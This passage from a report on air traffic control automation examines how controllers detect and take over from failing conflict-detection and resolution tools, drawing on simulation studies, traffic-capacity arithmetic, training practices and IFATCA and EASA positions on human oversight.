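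More recent experiments examine how the harm from a failure depends on what the aid does. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) assigned 192 participants to one of four arrangements in a simulated control task. One aid highlighted conflicts and near misses but left the participant to resolve the conflicts, while the other resolved them itself. Some participants had one aid and some had both, and the automation failed once. The table compares the share of participants who missed the failure with the share in the group that had only the resolving aid.

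| Aids provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the resolving aid alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

Participants also detected the failure 23.6 seconds faster when the highlighting kept working. When it failed, many of them missed the conflict, apparently because they relied on the colours to tell them where to look and treated an aircraft without a highlight as one that needed no attention. The failure of this simpler aid did the most harm, although engineers often assume that an aid which only points things out is safer than one which acts.

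In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues divided 204 students into two equal groups, each with an automated aid. One group's aid highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same level. The other group's aid resolved conflicts by making one aircraft climb 1,000 feet. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in total. The aid handled 24 correctly and missed six.

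The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they caught, but students with the resolving aid took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with them. This partly agrees with an earlier meta-analysis that Griffiths and colleagues cite, which found that more automation improves routine performance but worsens recovery when the automation fails.

In the time budget above, an extra 12.1 seconds would cut the remaining margin from 21 seconds to 9, and an extra 23.6 seconds would eliminate it. The comparison is rough because the students had about an hour of training in the task and a median of eight aircraft in the sector. Professionals should be faster. However, the students' tool missed one conflict in five, a rate no service would accept, and they had six chances to learn that it missed conflicts. A controller whose tool fails once in several years gets no such practice,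 so a failure could surprise them more.

Griffiths and colleagues also had the students rate their workload and fatigue from 1 to 10 every three minutes. For each point a student's workload rose above their own average, their odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. A student who normally caught 70% of missed conflicts would catch about 57% with one extra point of workload and about 43% with two. This matters in emergencies, which raise workload and may cause the tool to fail at the same time.

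The results for trust are less settled. An earlier study by the same group found that students responded more slowly after their trust in the automation had risen. In the new study, a rise in trust went with catching more of the conflicts the automation had missed. Air traffic services therefore have no good reason yet to adjust their tools according to how much controllers trust them.

Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, tested something closer to a real takeover. They recruited 20 professional controllers in Toulouse and analysed the data from 17. Each controller worked for 24 minutes in dense traffic, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once. For the first eight minutes they had a set of advanced tools, including one that resolved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft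 speeds, and for the next eight they worked without them. The tools then came back with faults, and the conflict solver marked aircraft as handled when it had done nothing about them.

The researchers measured brain activity and found that controllers performed better when signals of workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort were more closely connected. As evidence about takeover, the experiment has two weaknesses. The phases always came in the same order, so any effect of the faults is mixed with fatigue and practice. The performance score is also odd:

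score = (expert's rating / controller's own rating) · (1 / response time)

The score partly depends on how modestly controllers rate themselves. If two controllers respond equally fast, one who gets a 2 out of 5 from the expert and rates themselves 1 scores twice as high as one who gets a 5 from the expert and rates themselves 5.

The evidence on learned advice is mostly about whether controllers accept it. In 2026, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* compared how students and experienced controllers responded to proposed conflict resolutions with different amounts of explanation. In interviews, the experienced controllers worried about losing time, losing control and being "out of the loop". They said the algorithms did not fully capture strategies such as spreading the delay over several flights. They preferred the version with a single clear solution and no explanation,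 whereas students also liked a heat map that showed potential conflicts. Controllers' expectations in interviews are weaker evidence than measurements of how they respond to a failure.

### Traffic that the sector can no longer handle

Suppose a sector accepts 48 flights an hour with a tool, while unaided controllers can manage 40, and each flight spends 15 minutes in the sector. The average number of aircraft present is the hourly rate multiplied by the time each one stays:

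48 × 0.25 = 12 aircraft with the tool, and 40 × 0.25 = 10 without it

When the tool fails, the controllers have 12 aircraft on the screen and can manage 10. Two extra aircraft may not sound like many, but 12 aircraft form 66 pairs and 10 form only 45, so there are 47% more pairs to check. (These and the following numbers are again invented.)

More traffic is also on its way. Flow managers can keep aircraft on the ground, but most of the flights due in the next half hour may already be in the air. The controllers can accept 20 of the 24 flights due in that time, so the other four have to hold, slow down or fly through a neighbouring sector. A supervisor can also split the sector in two if another team is free, although the handover takes several minutes and the two teams then have to coordinate.

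Taking the task back is harder in an emergency, because the controller also has to talk to the crew, move other aircraft out of the way and arrange help on the ground. If this reduces the unaided capacity from 40 to 30 flights an hour, the excess in half an hour rises from four flights to nine. The handback and the emergency are also likely to coincide, because a runtime monitor is most likely to withdraw the tool during an emergency or a storm.

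Scheduled maintenance, known weather systems and expected staff shortages can be forecast, as *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* points out, so a service can reduce traffic before controllers take the task back. It can't do this for a sudden equipment failure or an emergency in flight. If a software fault makes the tool unavailable in every sector at once, neighbouring sectors can't take the excess traffic either.

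If a provider uses a tool to employ fewer controllers, there may be no second team to split the sector when the tool fails. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) listed staff reductions among the possible reasons for automating air traffic control. The figure of 40 flights an hour without the tool can also become outdated. Controllers who have worked with the tool for five years might manage only 34 without it, and nobody would know without measuring it.

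The most direct protection is to limit traffic to what controllers can handle without the tool. A limit of 40 flights an hour would be very safe, but the tool would then add no capacity. If tests show that controllers can cope with 11 aircraft unaided for half an hour, the limit could be 44 flights an hour, which keeps half of the capacity the tool adds. The provider could lower the limit when storms are forecast or when no second team is available. These limits are based more on arithmetic than on experiments, and their reliability depends on how accurately unaided capacity is measured.

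IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working paper from the international federation of controllers' associations, argues that if a provider does not train its controllers to keep their skills and those skills decline, it should reduce traffic volume and complexity to match the lower skill level when the system fails. A reduction made only after the failure comes too late for the aircraft already in the sector, so the provider needs to build at least part of it into the traffic limit for normal operations.

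### Alerts, explanations and safer instructions

An early alert saves time at the start of the budget, when the controller still has the most options. Two aircraft closing at 16 miles a minute get 2.7 miles closer in ten seconds. A monitor could warn that a tool is approaching the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), for example when the headwind reaches 37 knots and the limit is 40. Warning earlier would also produce more false alarms, which already tend to outnumber the true ones, as explained in the section on monitors.

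The alert should also be specific. A controller who is told only "Conflict detection degraded" has 12 aircraft to check, but has far fewer if the alert names two aircraft whose positions are out of date. The highlighting experiment also suggests that a tool should mark any aircraft it has stopped checking as unchecked, because controllers may take a missing highlight to mean that all is well.

Bowden and colleagues' results also support keeping a simple aid that highlights conflicts running beside a more capable one that resolves them. Participants noticed much sooner that the resolving aid had failed when the highlighting still worked. But if both aids failed, they were more likely to miss the resolving aid's failure than if they had only ever had that aid. The two aids should therefore not depend on the same radar feed.

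Displaying a model's confidence is meant to prevent two mistakes, which *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls misuse (accepting wrong advice) and disuse (rejecting correct advice). The display is less useful when the model is confidently wrong. It also takes time to read. Experienced controllers raised this problem in interviews and warned that the heat map could clutter the screen.

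Developers can also show why a tool proposes a manoeuvre. *Solution space path planning* (2026) describes a method by Herman that splits a reinforcement learning agent's reward into meaningful parts, so that a controller could see, for instance, whether the agent is turning an aircraft to avoid a conflict or to save distance. Such explanations seem better suited to planning and training than to the last two minutes before a conflict. There appears to be little direct evidence that explanations or confidence displays help working controllers catch failures.

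A more promising approach is to make the takeover less urgent. The examination that Carvell and colleagues adapted requires instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no more were given. If a tool had to meet this standard, aircraft already under control would stay on safe paths for some minutes after the tool was withdrawn, giving the controller time to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic before the next arrival needed attention. The agent Hawk fell short of the standard, so developers can't assume that a tool will meet it, but they could test for this automatically by simulating the loss of the tool at every step.

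### Practice, training and rehearsed withdrawal

Skills fade when people don't use them. This matters because, in simulated air traffic control, people who are better at judging conflicts by hand intervene faster and more accurately when automation fails. Manual skill explains only part of the difference in how well people intervene, so controllers have to practise noticing that the tool is wrong as well as finding conflicts.

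IFATCA's policy is that controllers should attend a refresher course at least once a year on the procedures, equipment and techniques in use, and should receive training before any new equipment arrives. The federation says controllers currently get no formal training on machine learning and its limits. It wants them to recognise and correct the mistakes that machine learning tools make, but does not want them to learn how to program the tools.

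Regular periods without the tool would give controllers more frequent practice than an annual course. A supervisor could switch it off on a quiet morning, when 20 flights an hour pass through the sector. This keeps controllers in practice at scanning the traffic themselves, but it doesn't prepare them for losing the tool with 12 aircraft on the screen. They need to practise that in a simulator, where nobody is at risk if they fail.

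Controllers already train for emergencies. In its competency framework, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, expects them to detect degraded equipment, assess the effect, and follow the relevant procedure or find a solution if no procedure exists. The framework also covers emergencies on board aircraft. Exercises should combine degraded equipment with an aircraft emergency, since that is the most demanding case. For example, an instructor could withdraw the conflict tool just after a crew reports an engine failure.

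A service can also rehearse the whole withdrawal, with supervisors and flow managers as well as controllers. It might proceed as follows:

1. In a simulator, the instructor loads normal peak traffic and withdraws the tool without warning. In some runs, the tool stays on and gives wrong advice.
2. Observers record how long the controllers take to notice, to give the first useful instruction and to return to a manageable number of aircraft.
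3. The supervisor decides whether to split the sector, and flow managers work out how soon a restriction would reduce the arrivals.
4. The provider uses the measured times and the unaided capacity to revise its traffic limit.
5. Once the results are satisfactory, staff repeat the withdrawal in the operations room during light traffic, with the tool ready to return.

Besides giving controllers practice, the exercise replaces the assumed 40 flights an hour with a measurement in step 4. Borghini and colleagues' experiment shows that professionals can complete such a sequence in less than half an hour. How often a service should repeat the exercise is an open question, and no published study seems to compare control centres that rehearse withdrawals with centres that don't.

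### Whether human oversight is enough

Developers, regulators and users of these tools agree that a person should be involved, but disagree about how much safety this provides.

IFATCA wants machine learning used only to support controllers' decisions, not to replace them. It says controllers should always be able to manage their airspace safely if the tools fail. Before introducing a tool, the provider should assess whether controllers could intervene, given the traffic and the backup systems. The federation expects a strong push to use AI to make controllers far more efficient, which would go against its own policies.

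IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the human contribution becomes more crucial as a control system becomes more advanced. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases its designers could not handle, while giving them less practice. IFATCA concludes that controllers should have an active role rather than only monitor. The experiments give this some support, but an active role did not protect the participants whose highlighting failed.

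EASA (2026) told aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the human to have a workable role, with training, alerts, the means to override the system and a way to recover, and it suggests that authorities ask whether that role is realistic in abnormal operations. For the head-on pair, authorities would ask the developer to fill in the time budget with measured times. EASA differs from IFATCA over the long term, since EASA's roadmap includes automated operations with limited or no real-time human intervention.

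According to IFATCA, EASA's guidance for human-AI teams also includes an objective that the system should detect poor decisions by its user in time-critical situations, then alert and assist the user. This could have helped the controller at Überlingen, who noticed the conflict late. But it could also do harm in a rare situation, because a model trained on ordinary traffic might flag an unusual but correct instruction as a mistake, and the controller would lose seconds dealing with the alert.

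Developers working on separation tend to be more cautious about machine learning than those working on flow. The head of the company behind SMART emphasises that people make every decision, which is a reasonable safeguard for flow advice given hours ahead. *Solution space path planning* states that "there is still a long way to go" before learned methods can be used in operational control. Its planner uses search instead of learning, so its developers have some interest in making that claim, but the small number of learned separation tools in service supports it.

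*Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (2004), written by EUROCONTROL staff, argues that air traffic management will always need people because no hardware or software is totally reliable, but adds that people are fallible too. A controller is therefore a good safeguard against a tool's errors only if the controller has enough time to act and can detect the error without relying on the tool.

Legal responsibility affects how freely controllers reject a tool's advice. IFATCA wants controllers to bear proportionately less responsibility as automation increases and their ability to intervene declines. It fears that, in practice, a controller who rejects a tool's advice and then loses separation will be held liable, even if the advice was optional. If controllers share that fear, they will be more inclined to accept advice they doubt, which would weaken oversight most in unusual situations, where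 the advice is most likely to be wrong.
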